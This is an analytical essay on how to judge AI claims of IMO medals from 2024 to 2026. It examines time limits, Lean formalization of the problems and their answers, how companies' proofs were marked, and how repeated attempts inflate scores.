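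Lean users noticed the gap at once. A July 2025 post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), which records their discussions, pointed out that OpenAI's model had about as much time as the students, but that nobody outside the company knew how much text it produced per second or how much computing it used. In another thread, Junyan Xu took the two announcements to mean that OpenAI's model had used both sessions and Gemini only 4.5 hours in total, but added that this didn't show how much computing either had needed. Gemini meets the time limit whether it used 4.5 hours in total or per session. Outsiders can't rule out that the systems that met the limit in 2025 did more computing per problem than AlphaProof, which exceeded it.

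### Working Christiano's time rule

A time limit for a whole session is easy to apply if the company reports its time for the session, but DeepMind's 2024 announcement gave times for problems instead. For that case, Christiano's terms on Manifold assume that time is split equally among the unsolved problems.

In his example, a system solves problem 4 almost at once, which leaves 4.5 hours for the session's other two problems, or 2.25 hours each. The company gets credit for one of those problems if it reports solving it in two hours, but not if it reports three, because the system would have run out of time with both problems unsolved.

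The same reasoning works for any session. Suppose the three problems need a, b and c hours of the system's attention, from shortest to longest. While all three are unsolved, each gets a third of the time, so the system finishes the shortest after 3a hours. The remaining two then get half each, and so on:

| Problem | Solved after | Counts if |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 3a hours | 3a ≤ 4.5 |
| Middle | a + 2b hours | a + 2b ≤ 4.5 |
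| Longest | a + b + c hours | a + b + c ≤ 4.5 |

In Christiano's example, a is about zero. A two-hour solution is finished after four hours and counts, while a three-hour solution would need six hours and would not count. The table also implies that whether a solution counts can depend on how quickly the system solved a different problem. If the system had solved nothing else in that session, the two-hour solution would not count, because three problems would have shared the time and each would have had only 1.5 hours.

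Christiano's assumption is harsh on a company that runs the three problems at the same time on separate machines. If each problem took three hours, the company would finish all of them in three hours, well inside the limit, but a bare list of times would look like a failure because the times add up to nine hours. Unless the system has an explicit rule for allocating time, the assumption treats the company's computers as if they could work at full capacity on only one problem at a time, so a limit that is nominally about hours also partly restricts total computation.

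AlphaProof's 2024 result is far from qualifying under this rule. With the geometry problem solved in 19 seconds, problem 6's share of the allowed time was about 2.25 hours, but AlphaProof needed at least two days to solve it.

### Seed Prover's three days

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered the 2025 olympiad by invitation with a Lean system called Seed Prover. Its research group, ByteDance Seed (2025), announced that the system had earned an IMO-certified score of 30 points, equal to a silver medal, "after three days of sustained effort".

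*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can work at three levels of effort. At the light level, it writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises, which takes an hour or two. The medium level adds separate work on the difficult intermediate steps. The heavy level begins with about 5,000 guesses about the problem, such as properties that a function in it might have. Seed Prover tries to prove or disprove each guess and keeps the ones it proves. After days of this, it has several thousand proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the best in its final attempt.

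Seed Prover's geometry program solved problem 2 in two seconds. The medium level solved problem 5 within a day, and the heavy level took three days each for problems 3 and 4. For problem 1, Seed Prover found the right construction in time but needed four more days to complete the proof, so it earned only two points. The paper's summary claims five of the six problems, and its results table shows that the solution to problem 1 came after the competition.

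The IMO committee required ByteDance to submit its proofs by 18 July, two days after the second exam, and this was the cutoff that mattered for its score. An IMO-certified score in 2025 could therefore come from days of computing, so a resolver could not infer from the certificate that a system had kept to the 4.5-hour exam limit.

With the gold threshold at 35, the amount of time allowed decides what Seed Prover achieved:

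| Time allowed | Complete solutions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours per session | Problem 2, perhaps problem 5 | 7 to 14, plus any partial credit |
| Until the 18 July deadline | Problems 2 to 5 | 30, including two for problem 1 |
| About a week | Problems 1 to 5 | 35 |

It is doubtful that Problem 5 counts, because ByteDance says only that it was solved "within one day". Problems 4 and 6 were still unsolved at that point, so under Christiano's rule Problem 5 had to be solved within 1.5 hours to count. That is unlikely, because ByteDance says the medium level often takes hours to days.

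In December 2025, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that a new version had proved the first five problems in 16.5 hours, and noted that five proofs matched the gold cutoff. That was still too slow, since the two sessions last nine hours together. If the system took the problems in turn, it must have gone over the time limit in at least one session. If it worked on all of them at once, the last proof arrived 12 hours late.

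Still, going from about a week to 16.5 hours in five months is good evidence for those who expected the time limit to stop mattering soon. It is weaker evidence that more machines would have been enough, because the design also changed. The new version can look up theorems in Lean's library, run short programs to test an idea, and store intermediate results as it proves them. ByteDance credits the gain to this design and to further training, and says the new version beats the old one on hard benchmarks with little computing. DeepMind had also met the limit by changing its approach, using a model that reasons in ordinary language.

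### The running times of 2026

By July 2026 the time limit made little difference to which AI systems reached gold, though it could still affect a perfect score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reportedly took 2.5 hours in total in the test by the investor Deedy Das. That is less than a single exam session, so it meets the limit however the time was divided among the problems.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reportedly took 491 minutes on problem 3. A contest session lasts 270 minutes, so under contest conditions its score would drop from 42 to 35, provided that its other solutions were fast enough. It would still earn gold, even under rules that ban partial credit, but a bet on a perfect score within the time limit would lose.

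Differences in total cost were much larger. Cline, which makes a tool for AI coding agents, ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about $17, roughly 140 times as much. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, but a cap on total computing would have had to fall somewhere in that range, and none of the bets specified one.

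## Does translating the problems into Lean by hand help the machine?

People rewrote the olympiad problems in formal language before AlphaProof, Seed Prover or Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, began to solve them. In 2024 some followers of the bet suspected that DeepMind's translators had also given AlphaProof the answers. DeepMind's later account shows that its Gemini model guessed the answers instead. DeepMind's own software could also have translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved. The 2025 systems got their answers from language models too, but their makers have published less about how they chose among the guesses.

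### What a translator decides

A Lean statement must specify details that an olympiad problem leaves to the reader. Problem 1 from 2025 is about lines that cover a triangular array of points with whole-number coordinates. A translator can describe the lines as objects in the plane, as the problem does, or describe everything with whole numbers. When Myers posted his Lean versions, Ralph Furman, who was testing language models on the same problems, wondered whether a whole-number version would be easier to solve.

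The choice could well matter. Many human solutions to this problem use the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the company's system found a more algebraic argument.

Translators can also help without meaning to. Myers chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, and before the contest he wrote Lean statements for every shortlisted problem outside geometry. He later noticed that his statements looked different when he had also written a solution in Lean. While solving a problem, he tended to move its conditions into separate definitions, which made the intermediate steps easier to state. A translator who knows the solution might define exactly the objects it needs. For example, Aristotle's proof of problem 3 from 2025 uses the set of prime numbers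 p for which f(p) is greater than 1. This set does not appear in the problem, so a translator who defined it in the statement would have supplied one of the proof's ideas.

Translation mistakes can help the machine or hurt it. If the translated conditions contradict each other, any claim follows from them, and Lean will accept a worthless proof. If the translated claim is false, no system can prove it. Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of error in miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems in Lean. Aristotle found four false exercises in a Lean version of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. In his guide to translating olympiad problems consistently, *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers warns of the "high risk of making mistakes". Writing a full solution in Lean exposes many such mistakes, but a translator has no time to do that during a live contest.

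### The missing number in problem 6

Problem 6 from 2024, as printed in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), concerns functions that turn fractions into fractions. It calls a function f "aquaesulian" if, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants must show that there is a whole number c such that, for any aquaesulian function f, the expression f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies. They must then find the smallest such c.

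The answer is c = 2, though a student who tried only the simplest aquaesulian functions, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, might reasonably guess 1, because f(r) + f(−r) is always 0 for both. Another aquaesulian function rounds x down to a whole number and then subtracts the leftover fraction, so that f(2.3) = 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. With this function, f(1) + f(−1) = 1 − 1 = 0, while f(½) + f(−½) = −½ − 1½ = −2. That makes two values, and a complete solution shows that no aquaesulian function has three.

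Without the answer, a student could spend much of the exam trying to prove that one value is enough. A student who knows that the answer is 2 knows that a strange function must exist and that looking for one with three values is pointless.

The Lean theorem that DeepMind published includes the answer, 2. It defines "aquaesulian", describes the set S of all whole numbers c such that no aquaesulian function gives more than c values, and then states that 2 is the least member of S, or `IsLeast S 2`. The proof must show that no aquaesulian function gives more than two values and that some aquaesulian function gives at least two.

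### The charge that DeepMind supplied the answers

The Manifold trader Balasar pointed to the 2 as a sign that the translation had done a substantial part of the model's work. A commenter on the forum where Christiano had posted the bet repeated the argument and extended it to problems 1 and 2. The commenter thought this was a better reason than the time limit to say that a bet on an AI silver medal in 2024 should have lost.

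Someone replied that the published theorem would contain the answer no matter who had found it. The system might have tried many versions of the theorem, each with a different number at the end, and DeepMind would have published the one the system proved. Another reader then found a public explanation from Gowers, one of DeepMind's two judges, who wrote that nobody told the program what to prove and that it worked from its own guesses, many of them equivalent. The commenter who had made the charge marked it as "probably retracted" but admitted they were still confused.

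Lean users had cleared this up on the day of the announcement. Wieser (2024), a member of DeepMind's team, had started a discussion called *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, where the mathematician Heather Macbeth asked whether AlphaProof had played in "easy mode", with the answers provided. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that it was "hard mode", and that otherwise he would have been tearing the claim apart. Wieser confirmed that AlphaProof had received statements with a gap where the answer belonged.

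Hubert and colleagues later described how Gemini made its 500 guesses per problem. It could run small Python programs and had some hand-written examples to imitate. The team wanted the right answer to be somewhere on the list, even if most of the guesses were wrong. Google DeepMind had originally credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer". That wording was loose, since Gemini and AlphaProof shared the job, but no person did it for them.

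The right answer to problem 6 was easy to list, because it is a small whole number and a plain list from 1 to 500 would have included it. The system still had to find out which guess was right, which was harder for some problems than for others. If nearly all 500 guesses were wrong, the number of wrong guesses that AlphaProof could not quickly refute was about 5 for problem 1, 10 for problem 2 and 465 for problem 6.

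The reason may be that wrong guesses are easier to refute in Problem 1 than in Problem 6. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers. If Gemini guesses "all integers", one line of arithmetic refutes it, since α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. In Problem 6, the machine has to find a strange function like the one above to refute a guess of 1, and refuting a guess of 3 means proving that two values are always enough, which is a large part of the solution.

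A translator who wrote in the answers would therefore have given AlphaProof much more help with problem 6 than with the other two. How much more is unclear, because Gemini often repeated itself and the 465 guesses may have included only a few different numbers. Hubert and colleagues do not explain how the system got from those guesses to 2.

### What may fill the gap

A gap also needs a rule against answers that only restate the question, a difficulty Buzzard has pointed out. In problem 1, the machine could fill the gap with "the set of all α that meet the condition". The theorem would then state that a set equals itself, so Lean would accept a one-step proof. Lean does not reject such an answer, because "the even integers" is also a set defined by a condition.

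In problem 6, the machine could answer "the least member of S" without finding that member. It would still have to prove that S has a member, which is the first thing the problem asks for.

People interested in the IMO Grand Challenge had known about this difficulty for years. In 2020, a Lean user asked how to state two "find" problems from the 2019 olympiad, and another replied that much discussion had not produced a satisfactory answer. DeepMind's software restricted what AlphaProof could put in the gap, but Wieser described only a check that the answer was the right type of object, such as a set of real numbers. That check alone does not rule out an answer that restates the question.

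Lean never checks a "determine" problem entirely by itself, because a person has to read the answer and decide whether it counts as an answer. This usually takes only a moment, since nobody would argue about "2" or "the even integers", but someone would have to rule on a strange answer, such as a formula that hides most of the work of solving the problem.

This mattered for every 2025 problem except problem 2, on geometry. Myers left one gap for the answer and one for the proof in his Lean version of each of the other five.

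Many of the benchmarks used to compare Lean systems are easier in this respect. In the discussion of Myers's statements, Oktai Tatanov, a newcomer to Lean, pointed out that miniF2F and PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, normally include the answer in the theorem. PutnamBench had a separate ranking for systems that work without the answers, but it was empty. Jason Rute, another participant, replied that at least one benchmark, CombiBench, did have such results. He thought AlphaProof had set a standard in 2024 and that people would be quick to criticise any olympiad system that didn't find its own answers. A high score on a benchmark that supplies the answers is therefore weak evidence that a system could win gold.

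### Christiano's test

Under Christiano's 2025 terms on Manifold, the translation must not help a human contestant or supply the answer, and it should generally stay close to the original wording.

The four systems that worked in Lean got their statements and answers as follows:

| System | Who wrote the formal statements | Where the answers came from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Human experts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Hubert and colleagues |
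| Seed Prover, 2025 | Human experts | Seed1.6-Thinking, a ByteDance language model | *Seed-Prover* |
| Aristotle, 2025 | Harmonic's team | A language model with mathematical programming tools | *Aristotle* |
| AxiomProver, 2026 | The system itself | Not reported | Axios |

AlphaProof passes the part of the test about answers. On the wording, DeepMind had consulted its judges beforehand, and they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate problems into Lean. Hubert and colleagues also compare the Lean versions to the translations that contestants receive in their own languages.

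That comparison is reasonable for problems 1, 2 and 6, which are nearly formal already. It is less convincing for problem 5, about the snail and the monsters, because the translator has to turn a strategy that can change whenever the snail meets a monster into a precise mathematical object. DeepMind's experts spent the whole first day trying to do this and failed. A student can easily understand the situation from the English text, so the Lean version might not help a student, but it spares the machine real work. AlphaProof didn't solve problem 5, so none of its points depended on that translation.

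The best evidence that the human translations made little difference is a side experiment in which DeepMind ran its automatic translation software on the 2024 problems. The software correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so AlphaProof could have worked from machine-written statements.

DeepMind would have taken a risk by relying on software to translate the problems. In a test on 50 representative olympiad problems, Hubert and colleagues found that the software translated 60% correctly on its first try. It succeeded on 81% of the algebra problems, 77% of those in number theory and 33% of those in combinatorics. Problems 1 and 6 are algebra and problem 2 is number theory, so if the errors were independent, the chance of getting all three right was about 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.77, or 51%. Translation by experts was an advantage because it spared DeepMind a roughly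 even chance of at least one bad translation, but it did not make the mathematics easier.

ByteDance's system is harder to judge. According to *Seed-Prover*, the language model proposed candidate answers before the experts wrote the Lean statements. An expert who already knew the right answer could have chosen which candidate to write up, and the paper doesn't give the number of candidates or identify who chose between them. *Aristotle* is just as brief about this step, though it gives the example of problem 3, where the system needed the constant 4 as its answer. If a person picked the right answer out of ten guesses, they did part of the work, and the result would fail Christiano's test.

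There is no sign that this happened, and neither company would have needed to do it. Shortly after the exams, the testing project MathArena published results for the leading general-purpose models. Andy Jiang, a regular in the Lean discussions, observed that the models seemed to get every problem except the sixth right at least sometimes. If so, ordinary language models could find the answers to the problems that Seed Prover and Aristotle solved, and the proofs were the harder part.

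Harmonic published its Lean statements with its proofs, which makes the wording of the statements easy to check. Its team translated only the problems, and its system, Aristotle, translated the many intermediate claims in its arguments. Myers had called for a shared version of the statements, but Harmonic wrote its own. Without a shared version, outsiders cannot tell whether a difference between Aristotle's and Seed Prover's results comes from the systems or from the translators.

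Geometry needed a different kind of translation because Lean's library had little support for olympiad geometry. ByteDance's geometry program builds diagrams by ruler-and-compass steps, with single commands for some more elaborate constructions. If an olympiad problem describes a point only by its properties, the translator has to work out how to construct it. This changes the problem more than a typical Lean translation does, and could conceivably give a contestant a hint. But the translation couldn't have given away the answer to problem 2, which asked only for a proof.

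Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, writes the Lean statement itself instead of relying on a human translator. If it worked in the July 2026 olympiad test as Axios had described two months earlier, no person could have included the answer in the statement or worded it to make the problem easier.

The machine can still mistranslate a problem and then prove an easier theorem than the one in the exam. To guard against this, DeepMind's translation software in 2024 produced many translations and looked for agreement among them, checked whether the meaning survived translation back into English, and had AlphaProof quickly try to prove or disprove the result. These checks catch many errors but not all, so someone still has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem.

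## Who marked the 2025 answers, and could the marks be trusted?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. Their models wrote proofs in ordinary language, so neither company needed a translator, but people had to mark the proofs because Lean could not check them. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its answers. DeepMind submitted its answers to the olympiad and reported the marks that the olympiad's coordinators gave.

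DeepMind's arrangement was better in some ways. But people who had marked at the contest objected to the word "official", and the olympiad's president vouched for less than the headlines suggested.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 | 35 |
| Markers | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Standard | All three had to agree | Same criteria as for students, according to DeepMind |
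| Who vouched for the score | OpenAI | The IMO's president |
| Who vouched for the running time and the absence of human help | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Proofs published | Yes | Yes |

### One point from silver

Five complete solutions earn 35 points, which was the gold threshold in 2025. Neither model earned any points on problem 6, and OpenAI's produced no answer to it, so losing a single point on any other problem would have left either model with 34 points and a silver. Only six of the 630 contestants received full marks on problem 6, according to the olympiad's published results.

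The gold claim is therefore less certain than any one of the marks behind it. If each proof has probability p of earning seven points, and the five are independent, the chance of gold is p⁵:

| Chance that a given proof earns 7 | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |

Someone who is 95% sure of each of the five proofs should be only 77% sure of gold. In 2024 or 2026, when the gold threshold was 29, the same five solutions would have scored six points above it, so a dispute over one point would not have affected the medal.

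A complete, correct proof earns seven points under any marking scheme, but the scheme determines how many points a proof loses when something is missing. Problem 1, for example, asked how many of the lines covering a triangular array of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The answer is zero, one or three. The natural solution shrinks the array to six points and then shows that three lines cannot cover them if exactly two are sunny. That last step is a short check of cases that a reader might find obvious, but a contestant who left it out would risk losing a point. OpenAI's model took this natural route, while DeepMind's used a less obvious argument that rules out the case of exactly two sunny lines along the way.

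Problem 3 was probably the most likely place to lose a point, because its marking scheme was harsh. If either model's proof had a gap there, markers without the scheme could easily have given it too many points.

### The objection to OpenAI's markers

Thang Luong, who co-wrote DeepMind's announcement, publicly challenged OpenAI's claim to gold. He argued that nobody could verify it because OpenAI had not had its answers marked under the olympiad's official guidelines (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*).

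Luong worked for OpenAI's direct competitor. The marking guidelines are also confidential, so only a company working with the olympiad could have met his standard. But he was right that outside markers did not have the guidelines, and because the score was exactly on the threshold, losing one point would have put it below. As Jackson reports it, Luong objected to the procedure and did not point to a mistake in any of the proofs.

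The same objection would have applied to DeepMind in 2024, when the company chose the two mathematicians who awarded its 28 points. But that score was easier to trust because Lean had already checked AlphaProof's three solutions, and one of the markers, Myers, had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

When OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced the result, he said that three former medallists had marked each proof independently and that OpenAI treated a score as final once all three agreed. He did not name them.

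Requiring unanimity is a strict test if the markers commit to their scores before they talk. If each marker has a one-in-five chance of missing a gap in a proof, three independent markers would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The real figure is likely to be higher, because experienced readers often miss the same gaps. If the three began with different scores and then talked until they agreed, their mark was closer to the verdict of a single panel, which gives less protection against error than three separate verdicts. This would not be improper, since Olympiad coordinators also reach their marks by discussion.

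OpenAI also explained why it had not used the olympiad's markers. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the olympiad had invited the company to a formal version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was concentrating on natural language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a natural-language option. Someone involved in the arrangements thought the olympiad would probably have included OpenAI if the company had asked. Both accounts can be true, but neither addresses Luong's point about the marking scheme.

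Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician who had defended AlphaProof's 2024 result, complained that companies were setting and marking their own homework. The companies did not literally set the 2025 problems, which came from the olympiad, but each chose the conditions of its own test, and OpenAI also chose the markers. This was no obstacle to settling Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky, because Christiano had said beforehand that he would accept a company's marking if it looked defensible.

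### What the olympiad confirmed

DeepMind announced that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results, using the same criteria as for students. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) went further, reporting that only Google had officially entered the competition. But the olympiad said, in a statement quoted by SpaceDaily, that technology companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models on this year's problems". The organisers are a better authority than the press on who entered, and they described private testing rather than entry in the contest.

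Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's score. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes him, via Google, as saying that the company had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score", and that the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. According to SpaceDaily, he also cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had been involved.

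These two statements are compatible because Dolinar's confirmation covers the text that DeepMind submitted, while his caution covers how it was produced. A marker can tell from the text whether a proof is complete, but not whether the model ran for four hours or forty, or whether a mathematician told it to abandon a bad idea. Particle News' *Google and OpenAI claim unofficial gold at math olympiad prompting benchmarking debate* summarises Dolinar's position in much the same way: a correct proof is valid whoever wrote it, but the contest is not a benchmark for AI.

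If a bet depends only on whether an AI's answers were worth gold, Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence for DeepMind, and OpenAI has nothing equivalent. If the bet also requires the AI to finish within 4.5 hours per session and without help, his confirmation isn't enough, and the resolver has to take DeepMind's word on those conditions, just as with OpenAI.

The olympiad's written rules don't define "official" for AI entries either. For a student's score to be official under IMO's *Regulations* (2025), the team leader and the coordinators must sign a form recording it, and the Jury must later approve the scores of all contestants. Neither these general regulations nor the annual ones for 2026 have a clause on AI entries. The general regulations date from 16 July 2025, the second day of that year's exam, but the annual ones date from 23 December, five months after the dispute, so the organisers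 had time to add a clause if they had wanted one.

DeepMind's certificate therefore came from a separate arrangement with the olympiad. The marks could still be right, and some evidence suggests that the arrangement was serious. ByteDance's certified score included two points for an unfinished solution to problem 1, so someone evidently assessed its partial progress instead of just accepting or rejecting each proof.

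### Laptops at the closing dinner

Some of the people who marked the students' work were unhappy about how AI companies sought marks from them. One was a volunteer who had helped to set and grade the problems. The volunteer's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), says that at the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions "then and there". The post does not name the company, but says it was not the one that had announced its result within an hour of the ceremony. OpenAI was the first to announce, so the employees were presumably from another company.

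The post appeared on 22 July, the day after DeepMind's announcement. It calls any claim that AI solutions were "officially graded" a misrepresentation "at best". The author argues that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from marking through a channel that all the responsible officials have endorsed, including those who led the problem setting and the coordination.

Another coordinator gave a similar account of the closing party and objected that such marking leaves out the confidential scheme, the team leader's input and the discussion among coordinators. This coordinator also said that no formal agreement governed the companies' participation. The olympiad publishes a student's mark even when it is zero, the coordinator pointed out, but a company could keep quiet about a poor result.

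Both accounts come from people who knew the process first-hand, and they agree on the main facts. They are good evidence that at least one company tried to get marks informally, but much weaker evidence that DeepMind's 35 points came from a conversation over dinner. Neither coordinator says so, ByteDance's deadline of 18 July shows that a submission process existed before the ceremony, and the olympiad's president confirmed DeepMind's total. Coordinators most likely marked DeepMind's answers under an arrangement that some of their colleagues had not heard of or did not accept as official.

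DeepMind's answers were marked without a comparison of scripts with other coordinators, a check that can move a mark up or down. DeepMind also had no team leader to argue for more points. If anything, that put it at a disadvantage, so it is no reason to think its marks were too high.

Within days, the organisers of another school contest showed how they could limit what companies say. The committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition, met in Bolivia from 23 July. Its minutes, IOI (2025), record that Benjamin Burton, a member from Australia, warned colleagues about the "immense backlash" that the IMO had suffered over AI companies. Critics mainly complained about a lack of transparency and advance notice, and they strongly wanted to keep attention on the students.

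The committee then considered rules for the companies' announcements, and nobody objected to them. A company competing at the site could say that staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction and that it had kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions. A company competing online had to say that nobody had verified or supervised its run for human interaction. The organisers also had to approve the results before publication. Under such rules DeepMind could still have announced 35 points from IMO coordinators, but would probably have had to add that nobody had supervised the run.

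The informatics olympiad also had problems. When its committee first discussed the matter, no company had signed an agreement, and protocols existed only for the one competing at the site. The companies were funding the competition, in amounts the treasurer called substantial. But the olympiad's rules distinguished a company's result from the conditions under which the company obtained it, a distinction missing from the phrase "officially graded and certified".

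### What readers found in the proofs

The best reason to accept both scores is that OpenAI and DeepMind published their proofs. A proof contains all the evidence for its own correctness, so readers who distrust the markers can check it themselves. They could not do this with a bare list of answers or a percentage on a private test.

One reader checked both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all six to earn full marks. Another thought the solutions they had looked at were complete, though OpenAI's were written in strange language. Neither had read all the answers. The first had not checked problem 3 and found geometry, the subject of problem 2, unpleasant to check. Their assessments are therefore least useful for problem 3, where the coordinators were strictest.

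The two companies' proofs also read very differently. DeepMind's are in polished mathematical English. Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the US national olympiad, compared OpenAI's to a talk by an inexperienced speaker who regularly mutters reassurances about being on the right track. The first reader found that OpenAI's answer to problem 4 went in circles for a long time before reaching a valid proof.

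A badly written proof can still be valid, but it takes longer to check, and its gaps are easier to miss. DeepMind's score is somewhat better supported than OpenAI's because its markers had access to the olympiad's standards and outsiders can check their work more easily. For OpenAI, three medallists agreed on every proof, and readers who looked at several of the proofs found no gaps. This is strong evidence that the five solutions were correct, but slightly weaker evidence for 35 points, because a correct solution with one careless omission might have earned six points instead of seven.

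A coordinator who has the 2025 marking scheme could use it to mark OpenAI's published answers at any time. That would remove the remaining doubt about the score, but not about the conditions under which the answers were produced.

### The procedure in 2026

A year later the companies followed a more definite procedure, described in *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易). On each day of the contest, the companies received the problems only after the students had finished their exam, and had to return their answers as a PDF by a deadline. The model read the problems in English, and staff were there only to keep the system running. IMO assessors from several countries then marked the answers by the olympiad's normal standards.

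GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* is shorter and agrees with this account. It quotes Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, as saying that the rules "strictly prohibited" any human intervention. Xiaohongshu reported that its model, dots-note-3.0, had scored 42 out of 42, and Huawei reported the same score for its system, Celia. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42.

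This removes some of the doubts about 2025, because the companies could not start until the students had finished, and they had a deadline and a regular way to get answers marked. Other doubts remain, because neither account gives the time limit or mentions an olympiad observer watching the machines. Unless there was one, the ban on human help still depended on the companies' honesty.

Xiaohongshu's model also had tools that students may not use. According to *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication Synced (机器之心), it worked in natural language but could run Python programs to help with its analysis. It wrote several candidate proofs, looked for gaps in them, revised them and repeated the cycle before submitting. OpenAI said that its 2025 model had worked without any tools. Under a bet that required the same conditions as for students, OpenAI's 35 points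 might therefore count and Xiaohongshu's 42 might not, even though the olympiad had marked only Xiaohongshu's answers.

The evidence for official marking is stronger for Xiaohongshu's perfect score than for Huawei's. Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously achieved full marks under the IMO's official judging. GMA News quotes Huawei on Celia's "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities", but doesn't report who marked Celia's answers. The general description of the procedure may well apply to Huawei too, but anyone settling a bet that required official IMO marking would have to ask whether it does.

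Public confirmation from the olympiad is also harder to find for 2026 than for 2025, when its president confirmed a score. IMO's *News* (2026) has headlines from that summer about the opening and closing ceremonies, the record attendance and the former contestants who won Fields Medals, but none about AI scores. The marking procedure, which remained vague in 2025, was much clearer in 2026, but confirmation came mainly from the company and the Chinese press.

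Doubts about the marking hardly matter for a bet on gold. A score of 42 is 13 points above the threshold of 29, so the markers would have to be wrong about the equivalent of two whole problems. A single lost point would decide a bet on a perfect score, as it would have decided the gold claims of 2025. If a resolver is 95% sure that each of the six proofs deserves seven points, the chance that 42 is the correct score is only about 74%.

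Xiaohongshu also published its proofs, so readers can check them. Problem 3 was a game in which two players divide up a length of wood. Wang Qiantong, a gold medallist at China's national olympiad, explained that people usually turn it into a question about whether a network is connected. The model instead used induction to prove a limit on how much wood one player can lose. Wang praised the solution's elegance, and Liu Hanzuo, who had won gold at the same olympiad twice, called the reasoning correct. Their comments appeared in very favourable coverage. They mostly concern problem 3, so they support the mark for that problem more than the total.

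The olympiad also has financial ties to the AI industry. The IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026) names OpenAI as a Diamond sponsor and announces free subscriptions for that year's gold medallists. The regulations bar the host country's coordinators from marking the host's own students, but no similar rule covers a sponsor's AI. The sponsorship casts no doubt on Xiaohongshu's marks. OpenAI's perfect score in 2026 came from a test by the investor Deedy Das, which did not involve the olympiad.

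## How many attempts and how much prompting may a result rest on?

In one test in July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model anyone could use, earned about 13 of the 42 points on that year's olympiad problems. In another test that month, it solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The two tests used different prompts and organised the model's attempts differently. In the second test, the model was also given hints at first. The resolution of a Manifold market about publicly accessible AI depended on which result counted.

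### What repetition does to a score

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

The effect on a whole exam can be much larger. Gold in 2025 took five complete solutions. If a model has a 10% chance on each of five problems, its chance of gold depends on what the tester does:

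| Procedure | Chance of five complete solutions |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each problem | 0.001% |
| 20 attempts at the whole paper, reporting the best paper | 0.02% |
| 20 attempts at each problem, reporting the best answer to each | 52% |

A tester who runs a model several times and reports only its best full paper gains little, because five lucky answers must still occur in the same run. Choosing the best answer to each problem helps more, because the lucky answers can come from different runs.

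In its 2026 test, Cline made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points, one above the gold threshold, are therefore the sum of its best scores, and it might well have missed gold in a single sitting. The 12-cent price covers only the best run, not all the attempts.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, p. If a model cannot find the key idea, p is zero and more attempts do not help. A model that uses its failed attempts to improve later ones can do better than the formula predicts.

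### Who picks the winner

The 88% figure also assumes that someone recognises the correct answer. A contestant submits one solution per problem, and a system that picked one of its 20 answers at random would have only a 10% chance of being right. To do better, the system would have to judge its own answers before they were marked, without the marks that let a person always pick the best one afterwards.

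A system can choose among its answers with a knockout tournament, in which the model compares them two at a time. With 32 answers, the winner has to get through five rounds. If only one answer is correct and the model picks it in 80% of comparisons, that answer wins the tournament 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 90% per comparison, it wins 59% of the time. The extra attempts help the system somewhat, but much less than if a person who had seen the marks chose the answer.

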